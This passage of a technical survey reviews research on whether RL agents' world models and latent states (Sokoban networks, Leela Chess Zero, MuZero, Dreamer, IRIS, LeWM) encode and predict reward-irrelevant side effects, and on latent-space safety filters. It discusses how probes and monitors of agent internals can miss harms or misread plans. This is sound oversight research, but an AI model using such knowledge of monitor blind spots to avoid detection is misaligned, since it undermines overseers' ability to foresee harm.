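Edits to the agent's direction succeeded over 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' study and 7% of the time in Taufeeque and colleagues'. The levels explain part of the difference. Bush and colleagues gave the agent two workable routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels where the alternative move was often bad. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths, edits to the agent's direction did decide which one it took. The editing methods also differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares and repeated the edits as the agent moved. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, so the rest of the latent state still encoded the old plan.

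The choice of what to edit also matters. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the 2024 network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Directly editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits along the probe's direction. The 53.2% figure probably underestimates the channels' effect, because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

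The 20.7% therefore depended on the probe's direction as well as the agent's use of the feature. A probe learns whatever weights best predict the feature, so it can rely on activations that correlate with the feature but that later layers don't use.

Another way to test whether an agent uses information is to erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly wiped what the network's channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current observation. Wiping the 59 channels that hold planned paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The non-path channels include 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret. Some of these could store details that don't affect reward, but nobody has identified any.

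### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is closer to AlphaZero, since its network learns from the results of a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network, without the search, works out later moves internally before choosing the first. The study used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't.

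Jenner and colleagues mainly used activation patching, which replaces part of a latent state with the same part from a slightly different chess position. Because the network itself produces each replacement, patching is less likely to cause erratic behaviour than moving the latent state a long way in an arbitrary direction. Leela has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could replace the numbers for one square at a time.

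The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. That move is the third in the line, counting the opponent's reply. Patching its landing square in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the change to the position, patching the most sensitive one in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe and intervention results agree, although the puzzles were ones where looking ahead was especially likely to help.

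Probes and interventions give different results for the opponent's moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extended the tests to the seventh move, which probes could still predict slightly better in the trained network than in an untrained one. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse. The opponent's reply affects who wins, so a probe can read a feature that matters to reward even when an intervention on it has no clear effect.

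A feature can also influence the network without determining its final choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles where Leela's intermediate layers favoured the correct move but its output didn't. Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and patching that move's square still changed the probability of the correct first move. Most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and the late layers replaced them with safer moves.

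Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the latent state so that Leela put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. With the best such edit, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000, the edit raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, while random directions, with their strength tuned by the same search, had much less effect. The edit also let Leela solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover existing answers. An overseer who can read a plan from the latent state, and even show that it has some effect, therefore can't be sure that the agent will follow it.

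### IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, March 2026) applied probes and interventions to two models that predict Atari games frame by frame. IRIS compresses each 64×64 frame into a 4×4 grid of 16 discrete codes called tokens, and a transformer predicts the next frame's tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. As with Dreamer, an agent can learn inside either model, and both are trained to produce accurate images.

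Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. These are the linear probes' $R^2$ scores for Breakout, using the best layer of each model:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

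Small neural network probes raised the result for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 in both models but barely changed those for the paddle and the game score. In Pong, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

The ball and the paddle are instrumentally relevant, but the displayed score is nearly irrelevant to future reward, as explained earlier. Probes recover the score from the models with a perfect $R^2$, but they also recover it almost perfectly from the raw pixels, so the models needn't have done more than pass it on. The probes may also be using the bricks rather than the digits. Each brick in Breakout is worth a fixed number of points, so until the player clears the wall, a weighted sum of the missing bricks gives the score. Changing the digits while leaving the bricks alone would test whether a model keeps the digits themselves.

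The result for the ball is better evidence that the models reorganise what they see, because a linear probe on the pixels failed completely. Most of this reorganisation happens early. A probe on the part of IRIS that produces the tokens already scored 0.83 for horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. However, the controls' scores below −1 suggest overfitting, since a full colour frame has 12,288 numbers and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. The pixels and the untrained model probably contain more information than these scores indicate.

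Zhang shifted the latent states in IRIS's fifth transformer layer along the probe directions for Breakout and used KL divergence to measure how much the predicted tokens changed. The correlation between the strength of the shift and the size of the change was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these features.

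A correlation of that size is what one would expect from almost any direction. For a small edit of strength $\alpha$ along a direction $\hat w$, the divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\hat w^{\top} F\,\hat w,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Unless the predictions ignore $\hat w$ altogether, the divergence grows with the square of $\alpha$. For evenly spaced strengths starting at zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is about $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$, the same as Zhang's figure. Without random directions for comparison, the correlation says little about the ball or the paddle.

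The sizes of the effects are more informative. At a strength of 40, the paddle edit changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball edits did, so IRIS's predictions are more sensitive to the paddle's direction. This doesn't show that the paddle moved in the predicted frame, or that an agent would have acted differently. Turning the predicted tokens back into an image would show whether the paddle had shifted the right way and everything else had stayed in place.

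### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

Two latent states can contain the same information in forms that are very different to plan with. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, showed this in August 2026 with variants of LeWM, one of the models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also probed. LeWM's planner uses no reward. It receives a picture of the goal, encodes it as $z_g$, and looks for actions whose predicted final latent state $\hat z_H$ comes closest:

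$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

One variant also learned to work out which action led from one latent state to the next. Another, DA-LeWM, learned this and also to predict what a demonstrator would do to reach a given goal. Wang and colleagues discarded the networks for these extra tasks before testing, so only their effect on the latent state remained. The table gives results for PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position, after one pass through the training data. "Rank agreement" is the correlation between the planner's ranking of random plans and their ranking by how close they actually came to the goal:

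| Model | Probe $R^2$, state | Probe $R^2$, action | Probe $R^2$, action towards goal | Rank agreement | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3 |
| With action task | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0 |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7 |

The probe scores differ by at most 0.03, while success rates differ by 43 percentage points. Most of that gap disappears with more training. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published 96% for LeWM. Wang and colleagues trained each variant only once, so some of the early difference may be due to chance. Rank agreement can't be the whole explanation, since it is about the same for the last two models in the table.

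The probed features all matter to the task, but the same reasoning applies to the vase. Suppose one number in the latent state gives the parcel's distance from the doorway, and another is 0 if the vase is intact and $s$ if it is broken. The goal picture shows the parcel in the doorway and the vase intact. A plan that delivers the parcel exactly but breaks the vase ends $s$ away from the goal, while a plan that spares the vase but stops half a unit short ends 0.5 away. The planner therefore breaks the vase if $s$ is 0.1 and spares it if $s$ is 1, although a probe reads the vase's condition perfectly in both cases.

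A planner that measures distance in the latent space can act on a feature that is irrelevant to the task. AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer instead choose actions with networks that learn from rewards and values, and those networks can learn to ignore such a feature.

### Why an irrelevant feature should rarely change the action

Suppose a value network's estimate rises by $c$ whenever the vase is broken, for no good reason. If the vase is broken with probability $p$, independently of everything else, this habit adds at least

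$$c^2\,p(1-p)$$

to the average squared error. Training reduces the error by shrinking $c$, even if the latent state goes on encoding the vase. A probe would still succeed, but an edit along the vase's direction should then change the value and the action no more than a random edit does.

As with Dreamer's reconstruction loss, the pressure is much weaker if the vase is rarely broken, so an accidental influence can last longer. The influence still changes what the agent does only if it is large enough to reverse a choice. In the parcel room, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.81. A one-step search would switch to the detour only if the network undervalued the square with the broken vase by more than 0.1. If the two routes were equally good, even a tiny bias could determine which one the agent takes.

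Correlations can also make an irrelevant feature influential. If the vase is broken in training exactly when the robot has crossed its square, a network can use the broken vase as a sign of progress without making any errors. Editing the vase's condition could then change the estimated value or the action, although the vase never affects reward. To rule this out, the experimenter has to break vases at random during the agent's training, because the agent has already been trained by the time the probe's data is collected.

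### Why it can still change the model's predictions

If Dreamer's latent state encodes whether the vase is broken, editing it from "intact" to "broken" should change the decoded image, and perhaps the images predicted for later steps, even if the predicted rewards and the actor's choices stay the same. A similar edit in MuZero might carry over into later predicted latent states, but detecting this would require a probe because MuZero has no decoder.

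When Zhang replaced IRIS's 16 tokens one at a time, the token covering the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The bricks may account for much of this, but drawing the next frame also requires the score's digits. A test that measures only changes in predicted frames could therefore count the score as "used" even if the score does not affect the agent's actions.

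Irrelevant features can also affect predictions of relevant ones if both share the same memory. Similarly, the random positions in NoisyShape may have corrupted DreamerV3's record of the shape. Such errors could affect the predicted rewards and, through them, the actor's training.

None of the interventions described here edited a feature that is strictly irrelevant to reward. Dreamer would be a good agent for this test, because researchers could edit the direction that represents the vase's condition and measure the effect on the decoded image, the predicted reward and the actor's choice. If the edit changed the image more than random edits did, but not the predicted reward or the actor's choice, the model would be predicting the vase's condition without the agent acting on it.

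## Do the models predict well for actions the agent rarely takes?

To tell whether an action has a side effect, an overseer has to predict what happens if the agent takes it and if the agent does something else. In the parcel room, that means comparing the direct route with the detour, or with standing still, since definitions of side effects often use inaction as the baseline. A trained robot takes the direct route almost every time, so its recent experience contains few detours and hardly any episodes of standing still. Its model therefore has to predict the alternatives from very little data.

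### Value errors in MuZero

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions really earned. For a sequence of $h$ actions from state $s_t$, the value prediction error is

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\,\right|,$$

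where $r$ stands for the real rewards and $u$ for the predicted ones. The model encodes $s_t$ once and then unrolls without new observations. If the real rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the predictions are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two sums are 1.9 and 2.125, so the error is 0.225. To score a model on a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the sequences the policy would produce, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel.

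Even on the agent's own policy, the error grew with the horizon. It was close to zero over short horizons, rose steadily until the horizon reached the number of steps unrolled in training (10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 for Breakout), and was much larger over 50 steps.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and at every stage of training they checked. The pattern seemed to grow stronger during training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became more predictable.

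The tasks may explain part of this. A skilled Cart Pole agent earns a reward of 1 at nearly every step, so a model that always predicted 1 would look accurate on the agent's own actions and fail only on sequences that drop the pole. An overseer still couldn't use such a model to predict what unusual actions do, because it would contain no information about their effects.

In another test, He and colleagues used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

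### Searching without the policy prior

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search rarely tries unlikely actions. The search formula multiplies each action's exploration bonus by the probability the network gives that action, called the policy prior. Suppose the prior is 99% for one action and 1% for another, and the first has an average value of 0.5 on MuZero's internal scale from 0 to 1. The second action has a value of 0 until the search tries it, so it can only be chosen once its bonus is large enough. With MuZero's constants, that takes about 1,600 simulations, compared with the 50 or so it typically runs per move in Atari. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the search, which gives unlikely actions a better chance of being tried.

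He and colleagues tested the model without this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend only on the model. The unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, planning in the model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true rules did. Planning in the model never beat the prior in Breakout.

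He et al. also measured errors along the search paths in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The learned prior kept the search closer to the agent's usual actions, and the value errors there were smaller than with a uniform prior. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search in the region where the model is reliable. An overseer who wants to compare the planned action with an unusual one has to use the model's predictions outside that region.

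The tasks were simple and deterministic, and the agents used MuZero's basic loss. He et al. caution that the results may not hold for models with additional losses.

### How little planning adds at test time

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found that a trained MuZero mostly doesn't depend heavily on its model when choosing moves, so its good play is limited evidence that the model predicts alternatives well. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and the control of three simulated bodies. They scored agents on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. An agent that searched during training but not afterwards reached a median of 90.3%, while one that never looked more than a step ahead reached 46.7%. Search matters a great deal for learning, but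 at test time it helped much only in Go and Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum).

He et al. saw larger gains from planning in their own agents. They suggest that the policy networks in the earlier study may already have been close to optimal, which would leave little room for planning to improve them.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn without using the prior. Performance dropped sharply, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five possible moves once and taking the one with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the prior without search. Since the simulator's transitions were exact, the errors must have come from the value network, which had been trained on few of the states that unlikely actions lead to.

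AlphaZero could have the same weakness because it also relies on a learned value network, but the positions in its search are always correct. MuZero's search can contain errors from both the model and the value network. When Hamrick and colleagues moved agents trained on Minipacman, a small Pac-Man-like game, to new mazes, scores began to fall at 125 simulations per move with the learned model, but not until 3,125 with the simulator.

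### When the data don't reveal what an action does

If an agent always takes the same action in the same state, its model can't learn from the data to separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. Suppose the next state is $z' = 0.5z + a$ and the agent always chooses $a = -0.3z$. Every transition in the data then satisfies $z' = 0.2z$, so a model that predicts $0.2z$ and ignores the action fits the data perfectly. But if the agent chose $a = 0$ at $z = 1$, the true next state would be 0.5 and the model would predict 0.2.

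Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, work out how bad this can get in linear systems with Gaussian noise. Let $\rho$ be the variance of the agent's action, given the state, in the direction where it varies least. They prove that a model can have an excess error of only $\delta$ on the agent's usual actions and an error of

$$\frac{\delta}{\rho}$$

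on actions that vary with a variance of 1 in every direction. If the agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its choices, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the error can be 100 times as large. The theorem says that such models exist, not that training will find them. In their experiments, though, models trained on data without action noise did predict the usual actions accurately and the alternatives badly, and both the predictions and the resulting plans improved as the actions became more varied.

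The loss in this theory covers every dimension of the state, so the problem can affect even features that the loss includes. In the parcel room, a model trained only on the direct route could learn to predict that the vase breaks on the first move, whatever the robot does. It would then also predict a broken vase for the detour, and an overseer using it to compare the two routes would conclude that the choice doesn't affect the vase.

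*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) tested how training only on demonstrators' actions affects a small world model in PushT, a block-pushing task. One version learned from 164 recorded demonstrations. Another also learned from simulated branches that randomly altered the demonstrator's actions for eight steps. Both took the physical state as input and learned to output it. They predicted equally well on the demonstrators' actions. On random actions, the first model's typical error in the block's state after ten steps was 14.8 pixels, compared with 7.1 for the second. By a normalised measure, the first model did slightly worse than using the outcome of taking no action as the prediction.

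The branches also made planning much better, raising the average share of the target that the block covered from 43.8% to 78.4%. But the better model still overestimated how well its selected plans would work, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress when they achieved 1.2. Choosing the plan with the best prediction favours plans whose results the model overestimates. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this model exploitation and treats it as a central unsolved problem. A planner that looked for routes on which the vase survives would have the same problem, because it would favour routes where the model wrongly predicts an intact vase.

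### Weak models behind strong Pong agents

Dreamer's model learns to reconstruct images, so it has more to learn from than MuZero's. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models work for a policy other than the one they were trained alongside. They trained DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM, all agents that learn inside world models trained on images. They then froze each world model and trained a new policy inside it from scratch, using the agent's usual method but no further experience of the real game.

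Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The last column gives the number of Atari games, out of 26, in which the new policy scored lower than the original agent:

| Model | Original agent | New policy, frozen model | Games with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | Not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 |

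DreamerV3 wasn't a strong agent to begin with, because the test allowed only 100,000 steps of real play, but the drop is still large. Dreamer normally imagines about 16 steps at a time, so very long unrolls probably aren't the main cause of the drop.

The predicted frames help explain this. When each agent's original policy chose the actions, the frames looked consistent. When a separately trained Pong player chose them, the ball vanished from DreamerV3's frames, and other models predicted balls that reversed in mid-air or a paddle that did not move as the actions directed. The separate player was competent, so its actions were not bizarre, but they differed from those the model's own agent would have taken.

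Lu and colleagues suggest that these models serve mainly to generate more data close to what the agent is already doing, while new experience keeps correcting them. To test this, they trained agents for 50% longer than usual, either updating the model during the extra training or freezing it. DreamerV3 finished at 1.0 with updates and −21.0 without them. DIAMOND also got worse without updates, but Simulus didn't. Constant correction therefore explains part of the gap, though the evidence comes from a single training run per agent.

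Adding a reconstruction loss for the ball alone could improve some of the models. In a separate comparison, where new policies learned directly from the predicted images, this raised DreamerV3's score from −19.2 to −13.4, but at only one of the three loss weights tested. The score was −21.0 at the other two. The same approach could help with a vase, but someone would have to specify the vase in advance.

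### Can one tell which action the agent took?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked for a property of the latent state that explains why models with similar prediction losses plan so differently. They studied LeWM and DINO-WM, which plan towards a goal image and use no reward. For each model, they trained a probe to infer the action from the latent states before and after it. They did this for real transitions, where the encoder produces both states, and for predicted ones, where the model predicts the second.

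On a task in which a robot arm moves cubes, the probe's accuracy on real transitions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success. For the model's prediction loss, the correlation was 0.50. Chen and colleagues then trained versions of LeWM with an extra loss that made actions easier to recover from real transitions, from predicted ones, or from both. The table shows the probes' squared errors, multiplied by 100:

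| Extra loss on | Error, real transitions | Error, predicted transitions | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.7 | 37 | 74 |
| Real transitions | 15.9 | 15 | 84 |
| Predicted transitions | 33.8 | 11 | 78 |
| Both | 15.4 | 9 | 84 |

Making actions recoverable from predicted transitions helped less, and probes trained on those transitions often failed on real ones. This is because the model receives the action as an input and can copy it into its predicted state, in its own format, even if it hasn't learned what the action does. So predicting different latent states for the direct route and the detour isn't by itself evidence that the model predicts different consequences.

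Even a good score on real transitions would reveal little about the vase, because the robot's movement is enough to identify the action. Chen and colleagues also didn't separate common actions from rare ones, although a planner that compares many candidate sequences depends on predictions for both.

### Telling an action's effect from chance

Comparing two predictions is harder still when the environment is random. Suppose a cat breaks the vase in 10% of episodes, whichever route the robot takes. If an overseer samples one future for each of two harmless routes, the vase will be broken in exactly one of them 18% of the time, and the routes will seem to differ. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as mixing an action's effect with luck. Its alternative is a counterfactual world model, which starts from what happened and predicts how it would have changed under another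 action, with the same chance events. If the cat broke the vase in the recorded episode, it also breaks it in the predicted one.

Such a model can provably be easier to learn when chance events are more complicated than the effects of actions. But it needs a recorded outcome to start from, so it is better suited to investigating an event afterwards than to warning about it beforehand. An overseer using ordinary Dreamer can instead average over many sampled futures, which removes the luck but leaves any systematic error about the unfamiliar route. MuZero's dynamics model is deterministic, so its predictions don't involve sampling luck.

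### Features that no loss corrects

These experiments all measured errors in rewards, values, game play, action information or the state of objects that matter to the task. None measured how well a model predicts a reward-irrelevant feature after an unusual action. Any conclusion about such predictions is therefore an inference from these results, and that inference is stronger for MuZero than for Dreamer.

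MuZero's loss never corrects predictions about the vase, even on the direct route that the robot takes every day, so the dynamics model may just copy "intact" forward. That would be right for the detour but wrong for the direct route, so comparing the predictions for the two routes would miss the damage. Errors about the vase could therefore be larger than the value errors that He and colleagues measured, and they needn't be smaller for familiar actions. They could also happen to be small, because most irrelevant objects rarely change, so copying is usually right.

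Dreamer's loss does correct predictions about the vase, provided that the encoder records the vase's condition. The reconstruction loss encourages the encoder to record it, and the dynamics loss trains the model to predict the recorded condition after each action in the data. The correction is proportional to how often the action occurs. If the robot takes the detour in one episode out of a hundred, a given error about the vase on that route adds about a hundredth as much to the average loss as the same error on the direct route. Training on stored experience helps, because it includes earlier episodes in which the robot still explored.

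Reconstruction doesn't remove the problem. Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero and got a slightly more accurate model, but the overall pattern of results was the same, and decoded MuZero states still blur as the model unrolls. In NoisyShape, DreamerV3 had plenty of experience of every action because actions were chosen at random, yet it still lost the shape in its imagined rollouts. A small object can therefore fade even when the agent has tried every action often, and rare actions add a second source of error.

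The ranking that He and colleagues used would be a good way to measure the effects of rare actions and reward irrelevance together. An experimenter could set the simulator to a recorded state, run likely and unlikely action sequences, and unroll the model with the same actions. Probes trained on predicted states would then read off two features of similar size and visibility, only one of which affects reward. If the errors for both grew equally as the actions became less likely, the main problem would be poor coverage of those actions in training. If predictions of the irrelevant feature were already wrong for the agent's usual actions, more varied experience alone would not fix them.

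## Could the latent state support foresight of side effects?

A latent state can help an agent or an overseer foresee a broken vase only if five conditions hold together:

1. The encoder records whether the vase is intact.
2. The record survives as the dynamics model unrolls.
3. The model correctly predicts what happens to the vase under the planned action and under an alternative, such as the detour.
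4. A probe, a decoder or the agent's own network can read the prediction.
5. The agent or the overseer acts on the reading.

Failing any one of the conditions is enough to miss the damage. For example, a model that copies "intact" from step to step meets the first two, but even a perfect probe will then indicate that the direct route is harmless.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. Suppose the robot saw someone carry the vase out of the room this morning. The direct route is harmless only while the vase is gone, but it earns the same reward either way. A latent state that predicts reward perfectly can therefore fail to distinguish the two cases.

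### The parcel robot under three designs

An AlphaZero-style robot with an exact simulator of the room meets the first three conditions without using its latent state, and simple code can check whether the simulated vase is broken. But the search compares only returns, which the vase doesn't affect. An overseer also has to know which sequence of moves the robot will follow. The search runs again before every move, so the robot may not complete the sequence that currently ranks best.

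MuZero's encoder can give the same latent state to a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one, in which case no probe of that state can distinguish them. A probe trained on predicted states might still appear to work by inferring damage from the robot's position, but if someone moved the vase, the probe would wrongly predict damage when the robot reached its old position.

Dreamer has the best chance of meeting the first four conditions. If the vase is in plain view, Dreamer's model could predict the broken pieces on the floor, and its decoder could render them. The actor would still take the direct route, because breaking the vase doesn't change the predicted rewards. To foresee the breakage, an overseer would have to unroll the model separately, with the actor choosing the actions as it does in training.

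### Predicting a visit to a blue tile

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested foresight of an event that never affects reward. In each Sokoban level, they painted a random empty tile blue without changing how it worked. A separate network, the predictor, then predicted whether the agent would stand on the blue tile within five steps.

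Every predictor received the current state and action, and in some tests it also received information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search visited most. For DRC, the recurrent Sokoban network described earlier, it was the hidden state, and for IMPALA, an agent that doesn't plan, it was the last convolutional layer. The predictors learned from up to 50,000 recorded steps.

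With MuZero's planned line, the predictor got all of the next five actions right in 87% of cases, up from 40%, and its predictions about the blue tile also became much better. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions about actions but not about the blue tile. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents may ignore the tile in their representations because it doesn't affect reward. The evidence is indirect, since they didn't probe for the tile's position. Giving the predictor all of IMPALA's residual blocks instead of only the last slightly improved its predictions about the tile, perhaps because earlier layers still encode it.

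However, Chung and colleagues modified the standard MuZero by adding a loss that trained its model to reproduce the raw game state, so that the model would also represent features that do not affect reward. The result therefore shows what a planner can reveal when its model is trained to represent the tile.

The best predictions came from training a separate world model of the same kind and running DRC or IMPALA inside it, but they depended on the model's quality. When Chung and colleagues cut the channels in the model's recurrent part from 128 to 32, an example of its predicted frames lacked the blue tile. The smaller model also lost relevant details, since it showed the agent pushing a box through a wall.

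Standing on a tile leaves no lasting change, so the experiment tests whether an overseer can foresee where the agent will go. This is only part of foreseeing what the agent will damage.

### Safety filters on imagined states

Robotics researchers have gone further and used world models to stop harmful actions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative when the latent state shows a failure, such as a fallen object. They then learn a safety value inside the world model:

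$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state. In practice they use a discounted version. The value is negative if the failure has happened or if no action can prevent it.

Let $\ell$ be 1 for a whole vase and −1 for a broken one. If the robot is approaching the vase but can still turn, the best action leads to a value of 1, so $V = \min(1, 1) = 1$. Once the vase is tipping over and every action ends with it broken, $V = \min(1, -1) = -1$, although the vase is still whole. Because $V$ takes the maximum over actions, it accounts for the alternatives that foresight requires. The filter allows the robot's chosen action if the predicted next state has a high enough value, and otherwise substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

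In a simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a recorded sequence that ended at step 28 with the blocks down, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip. The classifier alone did not detect the failure until the end. Over 50 runs, a Dreamer policy toppled a block 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it.

Toppling affected reward here, because Dreamer's reward included a penalty for it. Nakamura and colleagues also trained the classifier together with the world model, which may have caused the latent state to encode toppling. With so few runs, part of the improvement could be due to chance.

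Their test on a real robot is closer to an unrewarded side effect. The robot had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Its policy was trained to imitate people who lifted the bag from the wrong end while the opening was sealed, so the demonstrations contained no spills. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. It learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills, and Nakamura and colleagues trained the classifier only afterwards. Over 15 runs per condition, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. This is good evidence that an overseer can add a warning about harm to a world model that never learned from reward, but it doesn't show what an encoder trained on reward would have kept.

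### A literal vase

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) had a simulated arm put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The arm's policy learned by imitating demonstrations, without any reward. They trained a DreamerV3 world model and a failure classifier on 3,000 scripted recordings, including 1,286 in which the vase fell.

In the example that Cao and Bansal describe, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The model had learned about the vase and the classifier could recognise a fall, but prediction errors made the safety value too optimistic.

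Their remedy compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder produces when the real observation arrives. The sizes of recent errors set a radius $q$, and the filter uses the worst safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert \le q} V(z).$$

Suppose the predicted value is 0.4, it can fall by 0.2 for each unit of distance, and the filter takes over when the worst value within the radius is 0.15 or below. The worst value is 0.3 with a radius of 0.5, so the arm continues, but it is 0 with a radius of 2, so the filter takes over. In the vase task, this method had the fewest failures under ordinary conditions and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step in a test on a real robot, so computing time is not a serious obstacle.

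Cao and Bansal also prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings, the bound for a 100-step episode is $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17 = 47\%$ of steps, and it holds with 95% probability if the new episode resembles the earlier ones. The bound applies to errors in the latent state and doesn't limit how often vases fall.

The method also makes the agent cautious only after the model has made errors. If the model predicts the arm well and only the vase badly, its errors may stay small until the vase moves.

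### Which harms can the overseer label?

Like any probe, the vase classifier needed labelled examples, so someone had to record vases falling. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) recommends that the training data include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A model trained on those runs learns how cups fall, but it learns less about what happens to porcelain because plastic cups rarely shatter.

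*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tries to cover harms that are missing from the data. In one example, a world model's training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place in the next frame. A probe would have accurately decoded that safe position, so it would have given no warning.

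Seo and colleagues therefore train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure. They tested this on 1,000 starting positions in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three:

| Filter | Failures (%) | Unfinished (%) | Actions overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Known failures and disagreement | 20 | 8 | 38 |

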